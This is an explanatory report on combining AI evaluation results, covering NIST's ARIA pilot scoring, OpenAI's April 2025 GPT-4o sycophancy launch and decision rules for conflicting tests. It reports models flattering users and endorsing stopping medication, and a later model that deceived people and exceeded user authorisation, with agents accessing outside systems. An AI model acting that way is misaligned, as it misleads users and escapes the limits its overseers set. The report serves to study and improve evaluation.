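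The hospital can also keep part of every later stage open-ended. In the field test, patients should describe in their own words what they expect to happen before they see any fixed options, and some of them should come from groups the interviews didn't reach. If 5% of patients in those groups have a particular misunderstanding, fifty answers from them have a 92% chance of including at least one from a patient who has it, although someone still has to recognise it.

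## Merging results into one score: the NIST pilot

A hospital that tests its AI assistant in several ways ends up with a pass rate, a list of successful attacks and a few hundred patients' answers. Its board may ask for a single score for the assistant's risk. NIST has tried to produce such a score in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. For three chatbots in the pilot, ARIA 0.1, NIST published enough of the underlying scores for anyone to check how they are merged.

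### Three kinds of test on the same chatbots

Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. Each was a chatbot for at least one of three tasks: planning trips, planning meals that suited the user's diet, and answering questions about a TV series without revealing anything beyond the episode the user had reached.

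Every application went through model testing, red teaming and field testing. In model testing, an engineer, usually working alone, ran a fixed script to check that the application did what its developer claimed. The scripts, printed in NIST (2025), contain three prompts about the series *Friends*, five about a weekend in Baltimore, and eight about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including versions for a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy and someone with coeliac disease. Red teamers tried to break each application's guardrails, the rules about what it may and may not tell a user. Field testers picked their own series, meal or trip and chatted until they had what they needed.

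Seven annotators then read 508 dialogues from the three kinds of test and made 1,582 annotations, for example on whether the application worked as claimed and whether it violated a guardrail. The testers also filled in questionnaires. Red teamers reported how many attacks they tried and how many succeeded. Field testers rated how helpful, accurate and complete the information was, and said how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip.

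### Spoilers in place of dangerous secrets

The pilot's tasks are deliberately harmless. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) explains that NIST will not run evaluations with real personal data, but can instead test whether a model withholds information about fictional characters. Such a task leaves out the sensitive information but keeps the ways people try to get it. NIST can also reuse the same tasks for years.

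Plot twists stand in for information a system should keep from some people, such as private data or knowledge about dangerous biological materials. Meal planning stands in for systems that serve some groups worse than others. Trip planning stands in for confident false statements, such as driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu, an example from NIST's instructions to red teamers.

An application violates a guardrail if it reveals something prohibited or withholds something permitted. A developer therefore cannot get a good score with a chatbot that refuses every question about a series, but the guardrail score does not show which of the two failures occurred.

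Some of these stand-ins are closer to the real risk than others. An invented landmark and an invented drug dose are both confident falsehoods, so the trip planner task probably gives some evidence about the risk it represents. The TV task is less convincing, because developers train models to refuse questions about dangerous pathogens, whereas a rule against spoilers usually comes from the application's instructions. A model could leak the ending of a series and still refuse the dangerous question, or the reverse. Researchers would have to give the same models both tasks to find out how well one predicts the other. The hospital's problem is easier because it can keep its real task and replace only the data, as its security testers did when they attacked a copy with invented patients.

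### How a measurement tree works

NIST merges the results with a method that *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) calls a measurement tree. Each leaf is a piece of data, such as one person's answer to one question. Each node above the leaves summarises the nodes directly below it with a function that the designers choose, and the top node holds the final score.

The choice of function can change the top score, even in a small tree. Suppose four answers, 1, 3, 2 and 2, are grouped in pairs. If every node takes the mean, the pairs score 2 and 2, and the top score is 2. If every node takes the maximum, the pairs score 3 and 2, and the top score is 3. The grouping can also change the top score. If the first answer forms one group and the other three form another, the group means are 1 and 2.33, and the top mean falls from 2 to 1.67 with the same answers.

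The pilot's tree is called the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. It converts every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. It combines the answers to each question into an item score, then combines the item scores into one score for the annotators and one for the testers. For both red teaming and field testing, these two scores together give the test's result. Model testing has only an annotators' score, since nobody filled in a questionnaire about the scripts. CoRIx then combines the results of the three kinds of test into the top score, which represents the risk that the application is not valid and reliable.

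NIST decided which questions belonged in the tree after the testing was over. It included the field testers' views on helpfulness, accuracy, completeness, satisfaction and guardrail violations, but left out whether they trusted the application and whether they would cook the meal. In future rounds NIST wants to make these choices while it designs the questions, which would be better because people who choose items after seeing the answers can influence the score without meaning to.

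### Rebuilding the published scores

NIST published full scores for three combinations of application and task. The last row of the table is calculated from those scores and does not come from NIST.

| | A, trip planning | B, TV series | C, meal planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Published top score | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
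| Average of the three tests | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

Each top score equals the largest of the three results above it, which comes from red teaming for A, field testing for B and model testing for C. This agrees with Greenberg and colleagues' list of functions, which has a maximum at the top. With an average, A's low score in model testing would have offset part of its worse score in red teaming, and C's score would have been 4.16 instead of 6.30. A maximum suits a reader who wants a warning whenever any one kind of test goes badly.

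NIST warns that comparisons across the columns are not meaningful, because each column covers a different application and a different task. C's score of 6.30 therefore does not show that it is riskier than A, since C might have scored 3 at planning trips.

Lower in the tree, most of the functions are means. For instance, B's red-teaming result of 3.55 is the mean of 3.75 from the annotators and 3.34 from the red teamers. The published list also allows medians for field testing. Recalculating the scores shows that the field testers' own scores fit a median, while the annotators' scores for the field-test dialogues fit a mean of their items.

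For B, that median decides the outcome. These are its field testers' five items:

| Item | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Unhelpful | 5.00 |
| Incomplete | 5.00 |
| Dissatisfying | 5.00 |
| Inaccurate | 1.67 |
| Revealed spoilers | 0.00 |
| Median (published) | 5.00 |
| Mean (arithmetic) | 3.33 |

With the mean, B's field-testing result would fall from 4.29 to 3.46. Red teaming, at 3.55, would become B's worst result and its new top score. A developer would then start with the guardrails, rather than with the users' experience as in the published tree. The same change would raise A's field-testing result from 2.36 to 2.70 and C's from 2.80 to 3.01, without affecting either top score.

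A median summarises 19 people's answers to one question well, because one extreme answer cannot shift it much. It makes less sense across five different questions. For B, the median does not reflect how low the scores for inaccuracy and spoilers are, even though the task was about spoilers.

The 5.00 is also less alarming than it looks, because the typical tester was apparently neither pleased nor displeased. Field testers rated helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction from 1 to 7. Judging by the published scores, NIST spread these seven points evenly over the scale from 0 to 10, so a neutral rating of 4 became 5.00. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the score may indicate dissatisfaction or that users had noticed problems, but indifference would produce the same score.

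### A maximum of averages

Averaging at the lower levels dilutes the worst findings, so taking the maximum at the top is less cautious than it looks. In B's red teaming, the annotators' score averages nine items and makes up half of the result, so the guardrail item counts for one eighteenth. If that item had scored 10 instead of 5.40, with everything else unchanged, the red-teaming result would have risen only from 3.55 to 3.80. The top score would have stayed at 4.29 because field testing would still have been worse.

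In practice other items would have risen too, especially the red teamers' own report of successful attacks, which makes up a quarter of the result. But the weights do not reflect how much each item matters. The red teamers' score has only two items, so their opinion on whether the information was irrelevant also makes up a quarter, four and a half times the weight of the annotators' judgement on the guardrail. This may not have been intended, since an item's weight depends on the number of items in its group. NIST plans to explore explicit weights.

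The weights also affect which problems a developer has an incentive to fix. If B's developer had eliminated every guardrail violation that annotators found in red teaming, the top score would not have changed. If the typical field tester had instead given one point more for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, the top score would have dropped to 3.55. Greenberg and colleagues expect measurement trees to make gaming harder because they show how a score comes about. That helps readers who look at the whole tree, but a developer whose customers look only at the top score still has an incentive to make the chatbot more pleasant.

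### How firm the numbers are

The tree gives every score to two decimal places, without a margin of error. The scores draw on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions. Those samples would be reasonable for a usability study but are small for a scale with a thousand steps. Ideally, the uncertainty in each item would carry through to the nodes above it. Greenberg and colleagues are looking at ways to do this, such as bootstrapping, which recalculates the score many times from random resamples of the data to see how much it varies. For now, they consider the trees better suited to describing applications than to comparing them.

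Taking the maximum makes this problem worse, because the highest result tends to be one that came out too high by chance. Suppose an application's true risk is 3 in all three kinds of test, but with so few sessions each result comes out as either 2 or 4, with equal probability. Over many repetitions, the average of the three results will be 3, the true value, but the maximum will average 3.75, because it is 4 in seven cases out of eight.

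C's top score, which comes from model testing, may be an example. Annotators gave C 9.00 for not working as claimed and 7.00 for not responding to the query, and Greenberg and colleagues say these high scores come from small samples. They offer three possible reasons why C's results looked so much better in field testing. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed in the scripted tests, C may perform poorly on automated single prompts, or the scripts may not resemble how people plan meals.

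The published items count against the first explanation. Annotators also read the field-test dialogues and answered five of the same questions about both kinds of test. On those five, C averages 6.30 in model testing and 2.84 in field testing, and its score for not working as claimed drops from 9.00 to 1.88. The annotators also found far fewer problems in the conversations with real users, which leaves the other two explanations or chance. The developer would need to repair C if it really fails on single prompts, or the test if its scripts are unrealistic, but the top score is 6.30 in both cases.

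The annotators' judgements are another source of uncertainty. NIST's *ARIA Annotation*, a set of workshop slides, includes a feedback and calibration step meant to get annotators to apply the labels consistently. Before calibration, annotators asked whether a guardrail had been violated answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, so 29% of the definite answers were yes. In another 111 cases they could not tell. The calibrated labels contain 49 yes and 218 no answers, or 18% yes. The apparent rate of violations therefore depends heavily on which labels go into the tree, although the calibrated set is much smaller, so the difference does not show how many judgements changed.

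The scores for one item, low-value information, look suspicious. A, B and C score 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing, and all three score 4.69 in red teaming. Different chatbots doing different tasks are unlikely to pad their answers so equally. The whole category that includes this item has only 65 annotations, so the scores may have more to do with how NIST processed a few labels than with what the chatbots wrote. They are therefore weak evidence for Greenberg and colleagues' claim that superfluous content is a risk that recurs across the applications. Without the item, B's top score would be 3.97 instead of 4.29.

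NIST has developed the approach further since the pilot but has apparently not yet run a second round of testing. In June 2026, the programme's resource page, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, listed only materials from ARIA 0.1. In September, NIST added the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation for others to use. NIST (2026) also took public comments until 6 October on TEVV-Athlon, a separate draft framework for evaluating AI.

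### One score or several

The best argument for a single score is that decision-makers will combine the results anyway. A board member who reads three reports and feels "fairly comfortable" has also weighed attacks against patient satisfaction, but nobody can check how. A tree records the weights and functions, so a colleague can object to them and recalculate the score, as the median in B's field test shows. The hospital could also apply the same tree to each new version of its assistant and see at once whether anything had got worse.

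NIST makes modest claims for its score. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division responsible for ARIA, says that a single number is "often insufficient" and that evaluators can examine the particular behaviours behind the top score. ARIA is not a certification, and Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) write in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* that NIST does not define thresholds. There is therefore no set standard for judging whether 4.29 is acceptable. The pilot's rules also barred participants from using their results to make claims about performance.

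The strongest objection to a single score is that putting results on a common scale does not give them a common meaning. In B's column, a neutral opinion on helpfulness scores 5.00, and so do guardrail violations in model testing. Hardly anyone would consider the two equally bad, but they are equal on this scale. To merge them properly, someone would have to decide how many indifferent users are as bad as one leaked secret. Converting both results to a scale from 0 to 10 fixes that ratio without anyone having considered it.

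The objection is weaker when the items measure nearly the same thing. Averaging the answers to three questions about whether a reply was clear loses little information and reduces noise. Merging is most doubtful near the top of the tree, where the nodes measure different things. But a summary function can also return a category or text instead of a number, so a hospital that wanted a veto could have the top node return "do not release" whenever a security test fails.

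Greenberg and colleagues also describe a way to compare two trees without merging anything. If both have the same shape and the same functions, one counts as lower or equal only if its score is no higher at any node. Suppose the old version of the hospital's assistant scores 2 in model testing, 5 in red teaming and 3 in field testing, and a new version scores 2, 4 and 3. If no item below these has got worse, the hospital can conclude that the new version is better without choosing any weights.

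If the new version scores 2, 3 and 4 instead, the mean falls from 3.33 to 3 and the maximum from 5 to 4. The new version is better on both summaries, but ordinary users are worse off with it. Neither version is better in the node-by-node comparison, so the board has to decide whether safer appointments are worth more confused patients. The board needs all three results to decide this, so the hospital should put them on the first page of the report, each with its margin of error, and keep the merged score for tracking versions over time.

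## Deciding when the results conflict

Even with every result on the first page of the report, the hospital's board has to decide what to do when one method produces a worrying result and the others produce good ones. OpenAI faced this choice in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It made the wrong decision and published an unusually detailed account of how that happened.

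### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the reviews an update went through before launch. Offline evaluations covered areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. In spot checks, informally called "vibe checks", experienced model designers talked to the model to catch problems other tests might miss. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. Tests for made-up facts and deception mainly tracked progress. Frontier models also went through red teaming and tests for severe risks such as help with biological weapons. The last step was an A/B test with a small number of users, which recorded their ratings, preferences between replies and how much they used the product.

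The April update combined several changes to training, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

The offline results were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, tells them to avoid it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the offline and A/B results, and launched the update because users had responded well.

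The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong with the model. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists users' reports, including one in which ChatGPT endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

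*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a more specific warning. Employees told the reporters that the update, known internally as HH, won its A/B test partly because users were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH validated users with over-the-top language, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's account says that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. The difference matters because nobody can write a test for "slightly off", but a team that has named the fault can write one in a day or two.

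Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that the version OpenAI restored was itself sycophantic to some degree. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. An A/B test comparing a new version with one that already flattered people could not have shown the full problem.

In this case, the company overruled a qualitative warning from model designers who knew the Model Spec well. Ordinary users liked the update, so researchers who interviewed them might have heard mostly praise. The case therefore does not show that watching or interviewing users would have revealed the problem that the metrics missed.

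### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including personality and deception, as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to give spot checks more weight, sometimes run an "alpha" test with volunteers, and improve its offline evaluations, A/B tests and checks against the Model Spec. It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

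The best evidence that OpenAI kept any of these promises concerns measurement. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three months later, reports sycophancy results from both kinds of test that had missed the problem. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the result on the fixed set is weaker evidence than a test by outsiders would be. In October 2025, OpenAI added more evaluation sets alongside an update it had worked on with more than 170 mental health experts.

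A launch that OpenAI cancelled in September 2026 suggests that concerns about a model's behaviour can now outweigh its improvements in other areas. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model deceived people more than its predecessor did and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems said it still did not meet the standard. The warning came from internal tests, whereas in the April 2025 decision it came from testers' impressions. OpenAI also had reason for caution because its agents had recently accessed outside systems they should not have touched.

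The record on communication is mixed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* now announce quite small changes, such as a March 2026 update that reduced teaser phrases at the end of replies. Some entries list limitations, such as a June 2025 warning about lower audio quality in voice mode, but many list none. An entry for 4 February 2026 describes a cut in one model's thinking time. OpenAI had made the cut on 10 January and had lowered one of the settings by mistake.

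Another update reduced flattery on 29 October 2026, this time in GPT-6 Luna, the model that free users get. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures the company used. This disclosure was much more candid than the note for the April 2025 update, which described "subtle changes" that OpenAI hoped people would enjoy. But Infobae also cites the specialist site Mixed, which found no comparative results for the reduction in flattery, so readers could not tell how much flattery had fallen.

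Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged independent verification. It also asked who had approved the April launch and what threshold the launch had to meet. Nearly all of the later evidence comes from OpenAI. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether OpenAI now gives spot checks more weight, because only its internal decisions would show this.

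### What a favourable A/B test adds to a warning

Suppose that 5% of updates have a serious behavioural fault. Experts flag 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the sound ones. In A/B tests, users prefer 90% of the faulty updates to the old version, because people like flattery, and 80% of the sound ones. These invented numbers illustrate how the two results combine. The table applies these rates to 10,000 updates.

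| | Faulty | Sound | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| All updates | 500 | 9,500 | 5.0% |
| Experts flag it | 300 | 1,425 | 17.4% |
| Experts flag it and users prefer it | 270 | 1,140 | 19.1% |
| Experts flag it and users do not prefer it | 30 | 285 | 9.5% |

After a flag, the favourable A/B test slightly raises the chance of a fault, from about 17% to 19%, so it gives no reassurance. An unfavourable result would have lowered the chance of this particular fault, because users are less likely to reject an update that flatters them.

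Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The odds of a fault start at 1 to 19. The flag multiplies them by 4, because experts flag 60% of faulty updates and 15% of sound ones. The favourable A/B result multiplies them by only 1.125, because 90% of faulty updates and 80% of sound ones get such a result. However many users take part, a favourable result is reassuring only if it is more common among sound updates than among faulty ones.

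Some evidence suggests that people prefer flattery. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study, published in *Science* in 2026, of 11 models that gave advice on personal dilemmas. The models sided with the person asking 49% more often than humans did. The study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering replies and became more convinced that they were right. This supports the assumption's direction, but not the figures of 90% and 80%.

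The calculation also assumes that the two results are independent once it is known whether the update is faulty. Among faulty updates, users would like the flagged ones as often as the others, and the same would hold among sound updates. This may be wrong, because experts might flag sound updates mainly for an odd tone that users also dislike. If users preferred only half of the flagged sound updates, the chance of a fault after a flag and a favourable test would rise to 27%. The chance could fall by much less. If users preferred every flagged sound update and only 250 of the 300 flagged faulty ones, the fewest that the overall 90% allows, it would still be 15%.

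At 19%, there are about four sound updates with this pair of results for every faulty one, so holding them all is worthwhile if a faulty launch does more than about four times as much harm as a needless delay. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time and a working older version, so the case for waiting was strong. But the experts' false alarms are a difficulty. Lambert (2025) writes in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that slightly odd models are common in development and that it can be very hard to say what is off about them.

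### When disagreement means error

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to tell whether two methods disagree because one is wrong or because they measure different properties. Researchers measure at least two properties, each by at least two methods, and calculate the correlation between every pair of measurements. Measurements of the same property by different methods should correlate strongly, which Campbell and Fiske called convergent validation. They should also correlate more strongly than measurements of different properties do, even those made by the same method. This second requirement, discriminant validation, guards against scores that mostly reflect the method.

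The hospital could have doctors and patients both rate 200 replies for accuracy and for friendliness. Suppose the correlations come out like this:

| Ratings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, doctors with patients | 0.15 |
| Friendliness, doctors with patients | 0.70 |
| Accuracy with friendliness, both rated by patients | 0.80 |
| Accuracy with friendliness, both rated by doctors | 0.20 |

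Doctors and patients agree about friendliness, so the patients are not rating carelessly. But the patients' accuracy ratings follow friendliness far more closely than they follow the doctors' accuracy ratings. The disagreement about accuracy therefore comes from error in the patients' score, which mostly measures friendliness. The hospital should stop using that score as a measure of accuracy and should not average it with the doctors' score.

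If the hospital had asked patients how clear the replies were, a correlation of 0.15 with the doctors' accuracy ratings would not be a concern, because clarity and accuracy are different properties.

The GPT-4o results look more like the second case. The A/B test correctly showed that users liked the update, and the experts were right to suspect that it behaved badly. The mistake was to treat both results as measures of whether the update was good overall, with the experts' doubts as the noisier measure. If that were so, it would make sense to trust the larger sample. But if the results measure different properties, someone has to decide whether users' approval can make up for bad behaviour, and a larger sample won't settle that.

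A single launch doesn't provide enough cases to calculate the correlations that Campbell and Fiske's method needs. The hospital would have to build up the ratings over earlier versions of its assistant. It could then tell which of its measures are interchangeable before anyone has a stake in the answer.

### Three decision rules

A weighted sum multiplies each result by a weight and adds them up, so a good result in one test can offset a bad one in another. Suppose the hospital's old assistant scores 80 out of 100 for judging urgency, 85 for security and 75 for how well patients understand it, while a new version scores 95, 40 and 90. With equal weights, the old version scores higher overall, by 80 to 75. With weights of 40%, 20% and 40%, the new one scores higher, by 82 to 79. The 40 for security might mean that anyone with an account can look up a patient who is in hiding, and giving other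 people clearer advice doesn't reduce the risk to her.

Adding up the results makes more sense when they are all evidence about the same fault. Bayes' rule then amounts to adding the logarithms of the multipliers. In the invented example, the experts' flag contributes ln 4, or about 1.39, and the favourable A/B test contributes ln 1.125, or about 0.12. The flag should therefore get nearly twelve times the weight of the A/B test, and both results count against the launch.

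People who add up results informally, by contrast, can easily end up giving no weight to an impression with no number attached. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, and he argues that researchers and engineers instinctively trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. Many of the favorable signals probably also missed flattery, so it meant little that there were so many.

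The second rule gives each method a veto, so a launch needs an acceptable result from all of them. Clear writing then can't make up for a data leak. Taking the largest risk score, as NIST's pilot did, has a similar effect once someone sets a maximum acceptable score. OpenAI already had vetoes in April 2025, but only for its safety evaluations.

A veto needs a reference point, and the choice can change the decision. In the October 2026 update, the new version of GPT-6 Luna made more factual errors than the version it replaced but fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. A rule against doing worse than the previous version would have blocked the update, while a rule that only required it to beat the August model would have allowed it. The rule also has to allow for chance. On OpenAI's test of mental health conversations, the score fell from 51.73 to 48.68, with a standard error of about 0.97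 for the new version. If the old score was equally uncertain, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.7 points, so the 3.05-point fall is only just larger than chance would easily explain.

Under the third rule, a conflict stops the launch until someone explains it. In April 2025 the testers could have collected the conversations that felt off and named the suspected fault. They could then have run a few hundred prompts, such as messages announcing a reckless plan, on the old and new versions. They could have drawn on existing work. Georgetown Law links to two public collections of sycophancy tests, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

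Such a test can be far more useful than another general one. Suppose it catches 90% of faulty updates and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, again independently of the other results. Among the updates that already had a flag and a favourable A/B test, it flags 243 of the 270 faulty ones and 57 of the 1,140 sound ones. Before the new test, each of these updates had a 19% chance of being faulty. That chance rises to 81% if the update fails and drops to 2.4% if it passes, which is lower than before any testing. Either result makes the decision much easier.

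People may accept a weak explanation for a conflicting result because they want to launch. In OpenAI's offline tests, GPT-5's main model produced significantly more threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content than GPT-4o had. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual content and judged it to be of low severity, which is a proper investigation even though outsiders cannot check it. For the hate speech, OpenAI pointed out that its o4-mini model scored about the same. That shows the result was not unusual, but it does not explain why GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o. OpenAI promised improvements in both categories and launched the model.

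An investigation also needs a time limit and a rule for what happens when time runs out. If the launch goes ahead by default, people who want it only have to wait. A mixture of the rules seems best for the hospital. The hospital could reserve vetoes for a few severe harms, such as missed emergencies and leaked records, and investigate other conflicts for up to two weeks while the old version keeps running. A weighted sum would be useful only for combining several measures of the same property.

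### Separate demands in device law

US law on medical devices comes close to letting a failure on any one method block a product. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before they go on sale, and it asks for different kinds of evidence that cannot replace one another. The law might apply to an assistant like the hospital's, because the exemption for software that supports medical decisions covers software for professionals, not for patients.

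The first concerns performance. For the riskiest devices, the manufacturer has to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. For most others that need review, it has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

Security is a separate legal requirement, and high accuracy does not exempt a device from it. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which took effect in 2023, covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Manufacturers must submit a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities found after launch, show that their processes give reasonable assurance of security, and list the software components they use.

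For the third kind of evidence, user research, the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends testing a device with representative users when a mistake in using it could cause serious harm. It suggests at least 15 participants from each group of users, which gives a 79% chance of seeing a problem that affects a tenth of the group. The guidance asks the manufacturer to find out why each serious error happened and whether a better design would prevent it, and sets no pass rate. The FDA therefore uses something like the investigation rule, but within a single method.

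The FDA does not automatically reject a device that falls short on one of these demands. The human factors guidance is a recommendation, not a law. The FDA can ask for more evidence before it decides, and it weighs probable benefit against probable risk when it judges whether a device is safe and effective. A device for dying patients can therefore carry risks that would be unacceptable in a thermometer. But the FDA does this weighing after the manufacturer has produced each kind of evidence, so a manufacturer cannot use good performance data to hide a lack of user testing.

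The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, takes a different approach. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models and lists examples of evaluation methods, including question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, red teaming, simulations and human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without the model. A company chooses the methods that suit the model and the risk. It must include some open-ended testing, but it does not need a separate pass from each listed method.

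The code includes a veto at a later point. Companies define in advance what level of risk they will accept, and they may go ahead only if they judge the model's risks acceptable. The code separately requires them to protect the model against theft. But when benchmark and red-team results conflict on the same risk, the company has to weigh them itself and justify its conclusion.

Part of the difference is reasonable, because the FDA reviews products with a stated purpose and known users, which a general-purpose model lacks. The hospital's assistant has both, so the stricter approach is the better guide for it in any country.

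### What vetoes cost

Vetoes stop sound updates as well as faulty ones. If OpenAI's experts had a veto in the invented example, they would block 1,725 of 10,000 updates, of which 1,425 (83%) would be sound. They would still let through 200 of the 500 faulty updates.

False alarms accumulate as more methods can block an update. If four methods each wrongly flag 15% of sound updates, independently of one another, together they block 48% of sound updates. To bring the total back to 15%, each method could wrongly flag only about 4%. Evaluators would then have to demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, and they would miss more faults. The hospital should therefore count how often each method's past warnings were false before it lets that method's warnings stop a launch.

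Delay can also do harm. Suppose the hospital's new version would prevent one missed emergency a week, and the hospital delays it for six weeks because of a doubtful finding from a user study. The delay would lead to six more missed emergencies. Delay would have done less harm in OpenAI's case in April 2025, because the older version worked about as well for most purposes.

Formal reviews take longer still. The FDA aims to decide on most devices that claim equivalence within 90 days, not counting the time manufacturers take to answer its questions. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in just under a year, and five such reviews in a row would have taken 450 days. US law now partly addresses this by letting a manufacturer get a plan for future changes authorised in advance, then make those changes without a new submission each time. The hospital could do the same on a smaller scale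 by agreeing that a new leaflet needs only the benchmark, while a change to the calendar connection always needs a new security test.

A veto may also discourage people from speaking up. A tester who knows that any objection will stop a launch, and that five out of six such objections turn out to be wrong, might well keep quiet about a vague concern. If raising the same concern led to two days of targeted testing, it would disrupt colleagues' work much less, and testers would have less reason to wait until they were sure.

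## Why evaluation traditions resist one another

The hospital's board can weigh a security finding against a user study only if somebody has done both kinds of evaluation and brought the results together. But benchmark designers, safety engineers, security testers and user researchers often have little contact with one another. They belong to different evaluation traditions, which are professional communities with their own methods, vocabulary and standards of evidence. Organisations also tend to favour the methods they already know, as Mitra and colleagues remark.

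### Six paradigms, seldom combined

*Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 125 papers by what the evaluators wanted to know, how they tested and which field they came from. It identifies six groups, which it calls paradigms.

| Paradigm | Typical work | Usual summary of results | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Compares systems on standard tasks | Average | 72 | 57% |
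| Exploratory | Tests a hypothesis about why a system behaves as it does | Average, or a close reading of outputs | 18 | 14% |
| Construct-oriented | Infers an underlying ability, often with methods from psychology | How results change with the task, such as its difficulty | 15 | 12% |
| Evals | Looks for harmful behaviour, often by red teaming | Worst case or average | 13 | 10% |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | Seeks guarantees, for example about self-driving cars | Worst case | 10 | 7.9% |
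| Real-world impact | Measures what changes when people use AI, often in trials | Average | 4 | 3.2% |

The paradigm counts add up to 132, while the percentages imply 126 papers, so at most six papers belong to more than one paradigm. One of these papers combines benchmarking with evals by using language models to write a large, standard set of safety questions. Burden and colleagues add that developers of leading general-purpose systems commonly use both benchmarking and evals, but other combinations are relatively uncommon.

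The shares describe only the sampled papers. Burden and colleagues chose these mostly from the previous five years and looked for work that differed from what they already had. This probably inflated the shares of the rarer paradigms, although they think benchmarking may be overrepresented too. Counting papers can also miss cases where a company combines methods, because it may use four on one product and publish each separately.

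The survey also excluded studies of how people react to AI or think about it. The randomised study of medical advice would probably have counted as real-world impact, but most of the interviews and think-aloud tests that a hospital might run would not. The 3.2% is therefore a poor guide to how much user research exists. The exclusion also illustrates the divide between traditions, since the survey was meant to bring evaluators together but left out much of one tradition's work.

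### What divides the traditions

| | Benchmarks | Stress tests | Security assessments | User research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What evaluators select | Tasks | Rare or difficult conditions | Attacks | People |
| What they report | An average | Failures and their causes | The worst an attacker could do | What people understood, and why |
| What convinces them | A difference larger than chance | A failure that follows from one changed condition | An attack that works again | A pattern they can trace to what people said or did |
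| What they publish | Often questions and scores | Often little outside the company | Often nothing until after the repair | Findings that identify nobody |
| How long it takes | Hours | Days | Weeks | Days to months |

Some of these differences arise because the traditions are used to answer different questions, while others are habits that a hospital could change. Several of the differences come up in interviews that Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conducted for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a report from the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. They interviewed 26 people who carry out red teaming or have taken part in it, nearly all in the second half of 2023, and observed three public events.

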